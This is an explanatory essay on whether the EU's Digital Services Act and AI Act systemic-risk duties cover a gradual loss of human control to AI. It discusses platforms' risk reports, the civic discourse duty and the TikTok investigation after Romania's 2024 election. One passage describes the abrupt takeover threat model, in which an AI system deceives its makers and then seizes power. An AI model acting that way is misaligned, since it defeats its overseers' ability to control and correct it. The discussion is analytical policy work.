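# Systemic-risk duties for very large platforms and general-purpose AI in EU law, and whether they reach gradual loss of human control

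## The two laws and the slow harm they are tested against

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that require large technology companies to look for "systemic risks" in their own products and reduce the ones they find. The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and one chapter covers the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Legislators took the phrase "systemic risk" from banking supervision, where it has the fairly settled meaning of trouble in one place spreading until the whole system stops working.

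Some AI researchers now warn of a harm that is systemic in another way. As AI takes over more work and decisions, people could gradually lose their joint influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden crisis or anyone clearly to blame. Whether either law reaches such a harm depends partly on how the duties are worded and partly on which companies the laws bind, who enforces them, and with what means.

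### Whom the laws bind, and who enforces them

The DSA places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, once the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Their operators must assess and mitigate systemic risks in four areas, one of which includes civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user.

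According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary by a law professor at Royal Holloway, the Commission's list includes Meta, X, Google and TikTok, as well as the retailers Zalando and Temu, the travel site Booking.com and several pornography sites. Nearly half of the companies are not American. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox. Zalando and Amazon both went to the EU's General Court to get off the list, lost, and have appealed.

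The Commission enforces the rules for the designated services. National authorities, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise the others and sit on the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory group that the Commission chairs. A case against a very large platform moves from requests for information to a formal investigation, then to preliminary findings and a decision, though the company can settle by offering binding commitments. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices, with further penalties for each day it fails to comply. In July 2026, for example, the Commission gave the marketplace AliExpress until 20 October to submit a plan for correcting its failings, according to the law firm Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). An outright ban is unlikely, because Peers describes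 the threshold as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved. The EU's courts have not yet settled whether private individuals can sue a platform for breaching the DSA, so for now enforcement depends largely on which cases the Commission chooses to pursue.

The DSA has applied in general since 17 February 2024. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* page, designated services come under the special regime four months after the Commission notifies them, so for some of them it began earlier. The three services added in August 2026 come under the regime in December 2026.

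The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, works differently. Most of it sorts AI systems by what people use them for, banning some uses, such as social scoring, and regulating others, such as sifting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and which other companies can build into their products. The law binds the provider, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market, even if it has no office in Europe. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A smaller group, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Models fall into this top tier based on their capability,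 and the Act's first proxy for capability is the computing power used in training.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 111 of the Act, companies whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the duties, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. During the first year the office mostly talked to providers, and the Commission's help desk for the Act still calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice. The help desk also says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can use to show compliance.

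Beyond the dialogues, the AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a provider to mitigate a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that break the rules or refuse such a request, intentionally or through negligence. That percentage is half the DSA's maximum, but the power to seek a recall goes further than anything the Commission can do to a platform without a court. The office has started with one of its milder powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers in the top tier. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, read the requests as a sign that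 the cooperative year was over.

In its August notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission explained that its AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. A company that runs a designated service on its own top-tier model therefore answers to the Commission under two laws that define systemic risk differently.

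### Where "systemic risk" comes from

A bank run illustrates the original idea of systemic risk. One bank fails, depositors at other banks panic and withdraw their money, and banks that had lent to the failed one take losses. Sound banks then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and some of them fail too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, which brought it into policy, to the crisis of 2008. One of the most cited definitions it collects, by Kaufman and Scott, concerns the breakdown of a whole system as opposed to its parts. Schwarcz, refining the idea after 2008, wrote of an event that causes successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

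Two years after the crash, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) put the EU's own version into law and created the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The preamble sets the aim of a system resilient to "shocks" and mentions the risk of contagion. It also adopts three criteria from international financial bodies for judging how much an institution matters: its size, its links with others, and whether anyone else could provide its services if it failed. The term thus implies an initial shock, institutions tied closely enough to pass it on, and an eventual breakdown.

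This idea allows for risks that build up slowly. The same preamble faults earlier supervisors for failing to prevent the accumulation of excessive risks, which can take years. But that accumulation makes a crash more likely, and the damage comes from the crash.

The 2010 regulation also gave the task of monitoring systemic risk to a public body with a view of the whole financial system. The Board issues warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states and supervisors, who must act on a recommendation or explain why they have not. The DSA and the AI Act instead require the first assessment from the companies whose products are the suspected source of the risk. A bank's risk department would have had trouble foreseeing the 2008 crisis from the bank's own books, and a platform or model provider assessing its own service may face the same limit.

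Hacker and colleagues think the concept of systemic risk can apply beyond finance. They compare definitions from banking, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and find four recurring features: large scale, harm to a collective that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, possible irreversibility, and effects that spread in ways nobody can fully predict. None of the four strictly requires a sudden event, so a slow harm could have all of them.

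### Gradual erosion of collective human control

Gradual erosion of collective human control is the slow loss of people's joint influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and decisions, with no single triggering event. The best-known account is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that this process could leave people permanently "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

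They begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because institutions have never been able to run without people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned money by working too. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and police officers can refuse an order. Countries that live off oil revenue may show what happens when this need weakens, since their governments depend less on citizens and tend to answer to them less. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because ideas and customs need people to carry them, and those that ruin their carriers have tended to die out.

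AI weakens the need for human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones, whereas AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states to replace people. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses ground to one that does not, and a state that insists on human officials and soldiers worries about rivals that no longer do. Firms and students invest less in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which speeds up the replacement. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, so ordinary buyers have less influence over what companies make. Tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits. A police force that consists largely of software has few people who could refuse an order, and stories and ideologies can spread from machine to machine even if they do people no good.

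Losses in one area then speed up losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it repairs much of the economic damage, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less leverage over it. People can gradually lose control in this way without any AI system scheming or malfunctioning, even if each one does exactly what its users ask. They might even get richer as it happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.

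People can delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants without losing control, because they keep ways to change the rules or take the authority back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses different routes to catastrophe, reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. That definition is a useful check on looser versions of the argument, which seem to count any rise in automation as evidence.

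Most researchers on catastrophic AI risk have focused on a far more abrupt scenario, in which a system with aims of its own deceives its makers for a while and then seizes power. Such a takeover would have a date and an identifiable culprit, and somebody could have tested or contained at least one model beforehand. A manipulated election is a much smaller matter but has similar features. Someone pays for fake accounts or forges a recording, the vote takes place on a known day, and a court may annul the result and give voters another chance. In the gradual case, elections go ahead and the count is honest, but ministers rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and each election decides less than the one before. The comparison with banking therefore fits only in part. The systems are linked, but it is hard to identify a shock, and the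 breakdown may never be recognised because the country may be thriving by ordinary measures such as GDP.

This is all a forecast based on an argument about incentives and some historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues did not measure any loss of influence. They list measures that someone would have to develop, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and they concede that many institutions have no outside reference point to measure against.

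The main doubt concerns how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as driving change and society as passive. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that history is full of conflict, reversal and organised resistance, and that people respond to what they believe is coming as much as to what has arrived. Just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval long before machines had replaced anybody.

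This is a strong objection to the smoothness of the forecast. It is a little unfair about feedback, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and culture as counterweights, though mainly to argue that each can backfire. Their answer to why people would not simply notice the process and stop it is that those who hold out lose to those who do not. *Memetic Capture* (2026) offers a deeper reply. Culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture, so if AI slowly changes what people want, they may never feel a loss, and the resistance that Jedlička expects may never begin. This reply works less well for economic and political disempowerment, which *Memetic Capture* grants that people can in principle recognise. Someone who has lost a job to software, for example, can notice the loss without a theory. A harm that its victims cannot feel is also very hard to prove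 or disprove. This matters in law because the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on civic discourse, and a company could cite Jedlička's objection to argue that this effect is not foreseeable.

### Four questions

Whether a law reaches a harm of this kind comes down to four questions.

1. Does the wording cover the harm? If members of a parliament let a chatbot draft most of their amendments, a lawyer would have to decide whether that is an effect on civic discourse, a loss of control, or neither.
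2. Does the duty need an event or a measurable threshold? A forged recording released two days before a vote has a date and an audience figure, while the habit of asking an assistant whom to vote for might grow by one percentage point a year.
3. Can anyone trace the harm to one provider? If a country's newspapers replace their reporters with models from five companies, each company can point to the other four.
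4. What could the law make that provider do? The Commission can tell a marketplace to take down counterfeit goods, but it would need a different sort of order for a company whose assistant people consult simply because the answers are good.

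## The duty to assess risks to civic discourse, and what platforms reported

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse. Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks, and Articles 37 and 40 cover audits and researchers' access to data. Companies have published two full rounds of reports and part of a third, which is enough to compare the law's wording with how they have applied it.

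### The wording, clause by clause

Article 34(1), as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34 Risk assessment*, requires providers to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design or functioning of the service, from related systems such as its algorithms, or from the use people make of it. Because the duty covers use, a company must consider both faults in its product and what happens when the product works and a great many people use it.

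The assessment must cover four areas: (a) the spread of illegal content; (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and the freedom and pluralism of the media; (c) negative effects "on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security"; and (d) negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. In the last three areas, the duty extends to "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", so nobody has to show that the harm has already happened. Effects on well-being must be "serious" to count, but the clause on civic discourse has no such requirement. The list may be a minimum, since the text says that the assessment "shall include" these risks. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, reads it that way but found that companies seldom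 go beyond it.

An assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, considering their severity and probability. Recital 79, part of the explanatory preamble, suggests judging severity by how many people the effect could reach, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. A gradual loss of influence over public life would rate as severe on all three criteria, because it affects nearly everyone and is defined partly by being hard to reverse. Its probability is harder to assess, because companies usually estimate probability from past cases.

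Companies must repeat the risk assessment at least once a year, and also before they launch any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The pre-launch assessment is better suited to new features than to gradual changes in how people use existing ones. If use of an existing feature doubles over three years without a new launch, only the yearly assessment can pick up the change.

Article 34(2) requires companies to examine whether these factors influence each risk: recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems, and data practices. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, such as by fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. The company itself controls most of these factors.

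Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, with particular regard to fundamental rights. Its examples include changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms, adapting its recommender systems, labelling deepfakes and protecting children. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks, as it did for elections in 2024, and the European Board for Digital Services must publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them.

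Under Article 37, companies pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor who finds fault makes recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counted 19 audited services in 2024, the first year of audits, and all but one of the audit reports contained negative conclusions. Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub refuses to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe alternatives. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and civic discourse offers none as simple as whether a site has age verification.

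Article 40 could do more to detect a slow harm. Researchers vetted by a national Digital Services Coordinator can obtain a platform's internal data to detect and understand systemic risks, or to judge whether mitigation works. They must be independent of commercial interests, and the platform can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets. A sociologist who suspected that news was slowly disappearing from young people's feeds could, in principle, get the data to check, even if the platform had not considered the possibility.

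### What "civic discourse" means

Neither the DSA nor any other EU law defines "civic discourse". The fullest attempt to define it is *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse* (Calabrese and Reich, 2024), written for two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy. Calabrese and Reich argue that because area (b) of Article 34 already protects individual rights, area (c) must add something, which they take to be the electorate's interest in living in a stable and well-functioning democracy. They describe civic discourse as how groups of people reason together about what to do and who they are.

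Calabrese and Reich then named four conditions for civic discourse to serve democracy: it should be inclusive and pluralistic, respect differences of view, show a commitment to facts, and enable citizens to engage with their representatives and get their attention. They listed risks under each condition. These include familiar ones, such as disinformation and organised campaigns against civil society groups, and others with no culprit or specific date, such as echo chambers, polarisation, loss of trust in governments and media, and "news avoidance & news fatigue". They sorted the electoral risks by whether they arise before, during or after the vote, but gave no timeline for the risks to civic discourse.

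This reading could cover part of the gradual erosion of human control. If citizens ask an AI assistant to write to their members of parliament, and the members' offices use another to summarise and answer the letters, the exchange loses much of its purpose, which looks like a negative effect on the attention representatives give to citizens. However, the reading does not cover everything in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If wages made up a shrinking share of the economy, or software mostly ran the police, that would change who holds power without necessarily changing public debate.

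The European Board for Digital Services (2026) took a narrower view in its second report, published in July. It wrote that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that democratic debate includes tolerating lawful statements that others find controversial. This is a sensible limit, because a duty to keep politics agreeable would require censorship. But the limit concerns the content of speech and does not exclude slow harms, such as machines gradually taking over most of the writing in public debate, which could happen even if the debate stayed polite.

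In practice, a third reading has prevailed, which treats risks to civic discourse mainly as disinformation around elections. Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, points out that Articles 34 and 35 never mention disinformation, which appears only in the recitals as an example of what companies should consider. She attributes its prominence to years of work by politicians, journalists, academics and campaigners, and notes that researchers still disagree about how common online disinformation is and how much it changes people's views. The Commission's early guidance concerned Russian disinformation and interference in elections, and in February 2025 a code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct under the DSA.

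Griffin argues more broadly from this history that concepts such as civic discourse have no value-free meaning, so anyone who turns them into a list of risks makes political decisions about how platforms should be run. The law has companies make those decisions first and the Commission, a political body, review them. Her example is Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, who urged platforms at the start of the war in Gaza to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society organisations complained that he was pressing companies to suppress speech that officials found objectionable. The objection is stronger for slow harms. A false polling date is false whoever is in office, but judging that people rely too much on machines for their opinions requires deciding how much reliance is right.

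Others defend the vagueness. In *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak reported that many participants at a March 2025 workshop of researchers and civil society experts preferred a broad, open concept because it would remain adaptable. As a compromise, some suggested reading systemic risk broadly when researchers ask for data and narrowly, against set benchmarks, when the Commission judges a company's assessment. Participants also worried that a single party could capture an open concept, and that a narrow early interpretation could become hard to change.

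The reports give some support to both sides. The duty has adapted without amendment. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies rated artificial intelligence as an emerging threat in 2025, and that by 2026 generative AI had become part of how they assess every kind of harm. Guidance also changes what companies write. After the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, most companies began to measure their own processes against them, and Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated". So companies would probably write about slower changes in public debate if the Commission asked them to in similar detail. Griffin's worry would then apply directly to the officials who drafted the request. The law's wording may also come up for discussion, since the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites evidence for an evaluation of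 the law.

### How companies scored their own risks

The first reports appeared in November 2024 and covered assessments from 2023 and 2024. Companies may withhold a report until its audit is complete, so some were already more than a year old. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, analysed the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X, and Watolla compared the social media companies' scoring methods.

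Hardly any two companies used the same method. Meta identified 19 problem areas and 122 risks at Facebook, and spread civic discourse and elections over 11 of the areas. Google described a six-step method but gave no scale. Snapchat scored severity from one to three, while Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X used five levels. Companies also defined severity differently. X considered how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can remedy it, which comes close to recital 79. TikTok considered reach, scale, the nature of the impact and the groups affected, and based its probability score partly on "historical volume", meaning how often the harm had occurred before.

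That choice works against slow or unprecedented harms. Suppose a company multiplies severity by probability, as risk departments often do. A false claim about postal voting might score 3 for severity and 4 for probability, since moderators see such claims at every election, for a total of 12. A lasting decline in people's ability to argue about politics without a machine might score 5 for severity but only 1 for probability, because there are no past cases, for a total of 5. It would then rank far down the list, although its low score reflects missing evidence more than a low chance of harm.

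Companies also score each risk before and after their own safeguards. Facebook's score for child sexual abuse material fell from tier 5 to tier 2 after safeguards, and its score for hate speech fell from tier 4 to tier 2, while infringement of intellectual property stayed at tier 2. Reich and Calabrese could not tell from Meta's reports how the company chose its benchmarks or tested its measures. TikTok placed risks to civic discourse and elections in its top priority tier even after safeguards, but described their impact as moderate.

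### Civic discourse and elections in the reports

In the first round, most companies treated civic discourse as if it meant only elections. Google discussed only elections, although the clause also names civic discourse. It concentrated on election disinformation for Google Search and added voter suppression for YouTube. Google warned in its report of "highly motivated bad actors seeking to misuse our services", and Reich and Calabrese thought it recognised risks mainly where somebody was misusing a product. TikTok identified election disinformation as the only risk to electoral processes, although the two groups had listed six others. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, even though Instagram has younger users and depends much more on influencers and images.

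X's report differed from the others. It presented content moderation as a systemic risk in its own right, because removing posts limits expression, and cited research to defend its choices, including its reliance on Community Notes, in which users write corrections to each other's posts. On elections, it said that causation was difficult to establish. It mentioned that recommender systems might create echo chambers but argued that their effects vary too much with context to measure. That may well be true, but it is a convenient conclusion for X, whose duty covers foreseeable effects as well as proven ones.

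The mitigation measures were mostly ones the companies already used: fact-checking, labels, account verification, removing advertising revenue from some videos, and training. Reich and Calabrese found very little data on whether these measures worked, and even less on recommender systems, even though Article 34(2) lists those first among the factors to examine.

*From First to Second Iteration* (Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, 2026) covers the reports of November 2025 and adds LinkedIn to the companies reviewed. It scores each company from very weak to very strong on four benchmarks: whether the company examines its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can judge its mitigation measures, and how open it is about its teams and consultations.

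| Company | Own design as a risk | Breadth of civic discourse | Mitigation can be judged | Teams and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

The groups saw some progress but rated no company "strong" on anything. TikTok explained its recommender system more clearly and acknowledged that it can amplify content very quickly, but disclosed no negative findings. LinkedIn considered whether its design could make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character protects it. It did not treat civic discourse as a primary risk. X acknowledged more risks than its peers, but the groups thought it still gave priority to misuse. None of the five companies disclosed baseline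 figures or explained why it chose one measure over another.

These scores need some caution because the groups judged the companies against an interpretation of the law that the groups had partly written themselves. A company that takes civic discourse to mean elections will score badly on breadth even if its reading is legally defensible. The finding on mitigation is harder to dismiss, because Article 35 requires measures to be effective and nobody outside a company can tell whether they are without a baseline figure.

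As the two groups describe them, none of the companies' reports treats a slow change in public debate as a risk in its own right. X comes closest. In 2025 it discussed selective exposure (people seeing mostly what they already agree with) and chilling effects (people staying silent because they fear the consequences), both of which can build up without a particular event or anyone intending harm. But the groups found that X tended to describe such harms as happening to individuals, without considering their effects on democracy as a whole. X's emphasis shows in its 2025 assessment, where it wrote that risks to civic discourse may come from "false or misleading information, voter intimidation and/or suppression, presence of hateful entities" (quoted in the Board's second report).

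### The Board's overviews and the reports of late 2026

The Board published its first yearly overview on 18 November 2025. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), the announcement by the Polish regulator UKE, described the overview as presenting effective measures, although the Board had declined to call any of the practices best or even good. Watolla considered the overview largely a summary of what companies and civil society groups had already published. It followed the four risk areas in Article 34 in order but did not identify which risks were most common or how they differed between countries, although Article 35 requires both.

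She also accused the Board of leaving out foreseeable risks and covering only those that had already materialised. She cited the Board's statement that it did not present "an overview of risks that would have materialised", but this reads more naturally as a refusal to confirm that any of the listed risks had materialised. The two groups had a stronger complaint, that by collecting the companies' descriptions without comment, the Board had adopted their view of platforms as neutral tools that bad people abuse.

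The second overview, which covers February 2025 to February 2026 and draws on the published reports of 25 services, is better on this point. The European Board for Digital Services wrote that risks to civic discourse concern "the design, operation, and large-scale use of services" and not single posts, and named recommender systems and AI-generated summaries as relevant. The risks it then listed are mostly acute, such as wrong election dates, baseless claims of fraud, harassment of politicians, intimidation of voters and foreign interference. Companies and civil society groups told the Board that these risks are worst around elections but persist at other times.

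The few hints of more gradual harm came mainly from civil society. Some groups worried that disinformation lowers minors' trust in public authorities while their personalities are still forming. Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, wrote that realistic AI content was "displacing legitimate coverage and shaping public opinion". Democracy Reporting International, which works on elections, had found that chatbots gave wrong or invented answers to ordinary questions about candidates and voting rules, so it argued that the risk lay in routine use. Of the companies the Board quoted on civic discourse, the pornography site XNXX looked furthest beyond the effects of single posts. It wrote that sexualised disinformation extends gender-based violence "into broader social and economic structures".

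By 1 December 2026 only some of that year's reports were out. Scott and Jahangir searched them with an AI tool that matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use other terms. They found four common topics in the reports of 12 services: the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Civic discourse was not among them. Companies may still have covered it, but their attention had moved. They also still tended to look for the causes of risks outside their own services. X was under investigation over sexualised images made with its own chatbot, Grok, but wrote about such images mostly as something that people make elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but did not make clear whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. A single year's figure without a total cannot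 show whether the share of AI-generated video is growing.

Google's new entries are more relevant to slow harms. Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. An unhealthy attachment forms gradually through ordinary use, without any bad actor. Google has therefore accepted that a habit can be a risk under the DSA when it damages someone's health, which falls under area (d). No company seems to have asked whether a habit could also damage public debate, which falls under area (c).

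### The four questions

The duty to assess risks to civic discourse covers gradual loss of human control only where the harm passes through public debate. If people come to rely on a few automated sources for their political opinions, and those sources narrow the range of views people hear, that affects civic discourse on any natural reading, and perhaps also media pluralism under area (b). A company could still cite Jedlička and call the effect unforeseeable, but that argument gets weaker with each year of published warnings. Civil society groups have begun to describe such effects to the Board.

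The duty in Article 34 doesn't depend on an event or a measurable threshold. A yearly assessment would suit even a harm that grows by one percentage point a year, if the company measured the same thing each time. The two groups asked for such figures, including how diverse the content users see is and how strongly the platform amplifies political posts. Until companies publish them, the practical threshold is whatever a moderation team can count, which favours incidents over gradual harms.

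Harm to civic discourse may be hard to trace to one provider. Article 34 confines each company to its own service, and none of the companies carried out an assessment across platforms, although Jóźwiak notes that a study for the Commission on Russian disinformation pointed to the need for one. X described itself in its 2024 report as "situated in a multi-platform risk environment", which was partly an excuse but also a fair description of how people get their news. The law does not require a service to be the only cause of a risk, so contributing to the risk might be enough to trigger the duty to assess it. However, scholars at the 2025 workshop expected companies to challenge fines for systemic risk in court, and doubted that the data then available would support the fines.

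The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching the duties to assess and mitigate risks, and demanded a correction plan due in October. According to datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*, the Board has a month from receiving the plan to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide. The failings included product checks that sellers could evade by listing goods in the wrong category. For civic discourse, the nearest equivalent fixes are the changes that Calabrese and Reich proposed in 2024, such as showing users a wider range of opinions and giving more prominence to posts that appeal across political groups. The Commission could probably order a platform to test changes like these, and has begun to treat design as a source of risk in its proceedings over addictive features. It could not require users to read opposing views, and it would have to justify each order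 against freedom of expression.

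## The Romanian election of 2024 and the election guidelines

Romania's presidential election of November 2024 is the case where the duty on civic discourse and elections ought to work best. The alleged harm had an identifiable date, platform and beneficiary, and a court ruling followed within two weeks. The Commission had published detailed guidelines on elections earlier that year, and it is now rewriting them, partly because of what has happened since.

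### From the first round to the investigation

Romania elects its president in two rounds, with a run-off between the top two candidates. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent who had been a long shot, won the first round with almost 23% of the vote (Eunews, 2024). His campaign supposedly had no funding, and attention soon turned to TikTok, where he had become highly visible.

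The Romanian authorities then declassified intelligence documents on the campaign. According to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*, the documents alleged that Moscow had organised a sprawling social media operation on Georgescu's behalf. The intelligence services also alleged that one TikTok user had paid influencers $381,000 to promote him, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* put his undeclared support through TikTok at more than €1 million. TikTok denied the allegations and said it accepts no paid political advertising.

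On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on systemic risks to elections and civic discourse in the EU. The order covered national elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. Such an order does not accuse the platform of wrongdoing, but it protects evidence of how a network of fake accounts operated, which the platform might otherwise delete when it removes the network.

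The next day, two days before the planned run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round. It relied partly on the intelligence findings, according to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), published by the DSA Observatory. The court later ordered a new election for May 2025 in which Georgescu could not stand, according to Brussels Signal (2025). George Simion, a hard-right nationalist, led the first round of that vote (EU Law Radar) but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan.

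The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over a suspected failure to assess and mitigate risks to election integrity (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The investigation covers TikTok's recommender system, in particular whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit it, and TikTok's policy on political advertising and paid political content. For both, the Commission is also asking whether TikTok took enough account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. A platform with too few moderators who read Romanian, for instance, might miss a campaign that it would have caught in English.

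If the Commission confirms its suspicions, TikTok will have breached Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). The Commission drew on the declassified intelligence, third-party reports, TikTok's answers to its questions and TikTok's own risk assessments from 2023 and 2024. The yearly assessments therefore also serve as a record of what a company thought its risks were before anything went wrong.

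The case has moved slowly. In January 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed that it was still open and that the Commission was still collecting data (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, urged the Commission to publish its results (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). On 8 October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission was still requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections might supply more (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). Going by its public statements, the Commission had made no finding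 on the Romanian election by early December 2026. By then it had told TikTok to change its feed in separate proceedings over the platform's design, which it opened ten months before the Romanian case (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

### What is established and what is disputed

It is well established that fake accounts promoted Georgescu, because TikTok itself has reported it. Romanian intelligence described a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 accounts, and TikTok said it had banned a network of more than 26,000. In 2025 TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts, which worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted comments on a large scale in favour of Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. The three figures are close enough that they may describe one operation counted at different times. TikTok dated the network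 of 27,217 accounts to December 2024, after the first round, though the date may only show when it found them. It also reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024. There is also good evidence that some influencers took money to promote a candidate and did not disclose it.

It is much less clear who was behind the campaign. A company that sells fake comments will presumably sell them to anybody, so finding the network does not identify the customer. The claim that Moscow organised the campaign rests mainly on the intelligence documents. TikTok's data might confirm or weaken that evidence, but few people outside TikTok and the Commission can see it.

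The effect on the result is also disputed. Thousands of fake comments can make a video look popular, and a recommender system may then show it to more real people, but those people still have to watch it, like it and vote. Albert left open whether malicious actors or ordinary users did most to spread the videos. Simion's lead in the re-run suggests that many Romanians wanted a hard-right president anyway, but it doesn't show whether Georgescu would have reached 23% without help.

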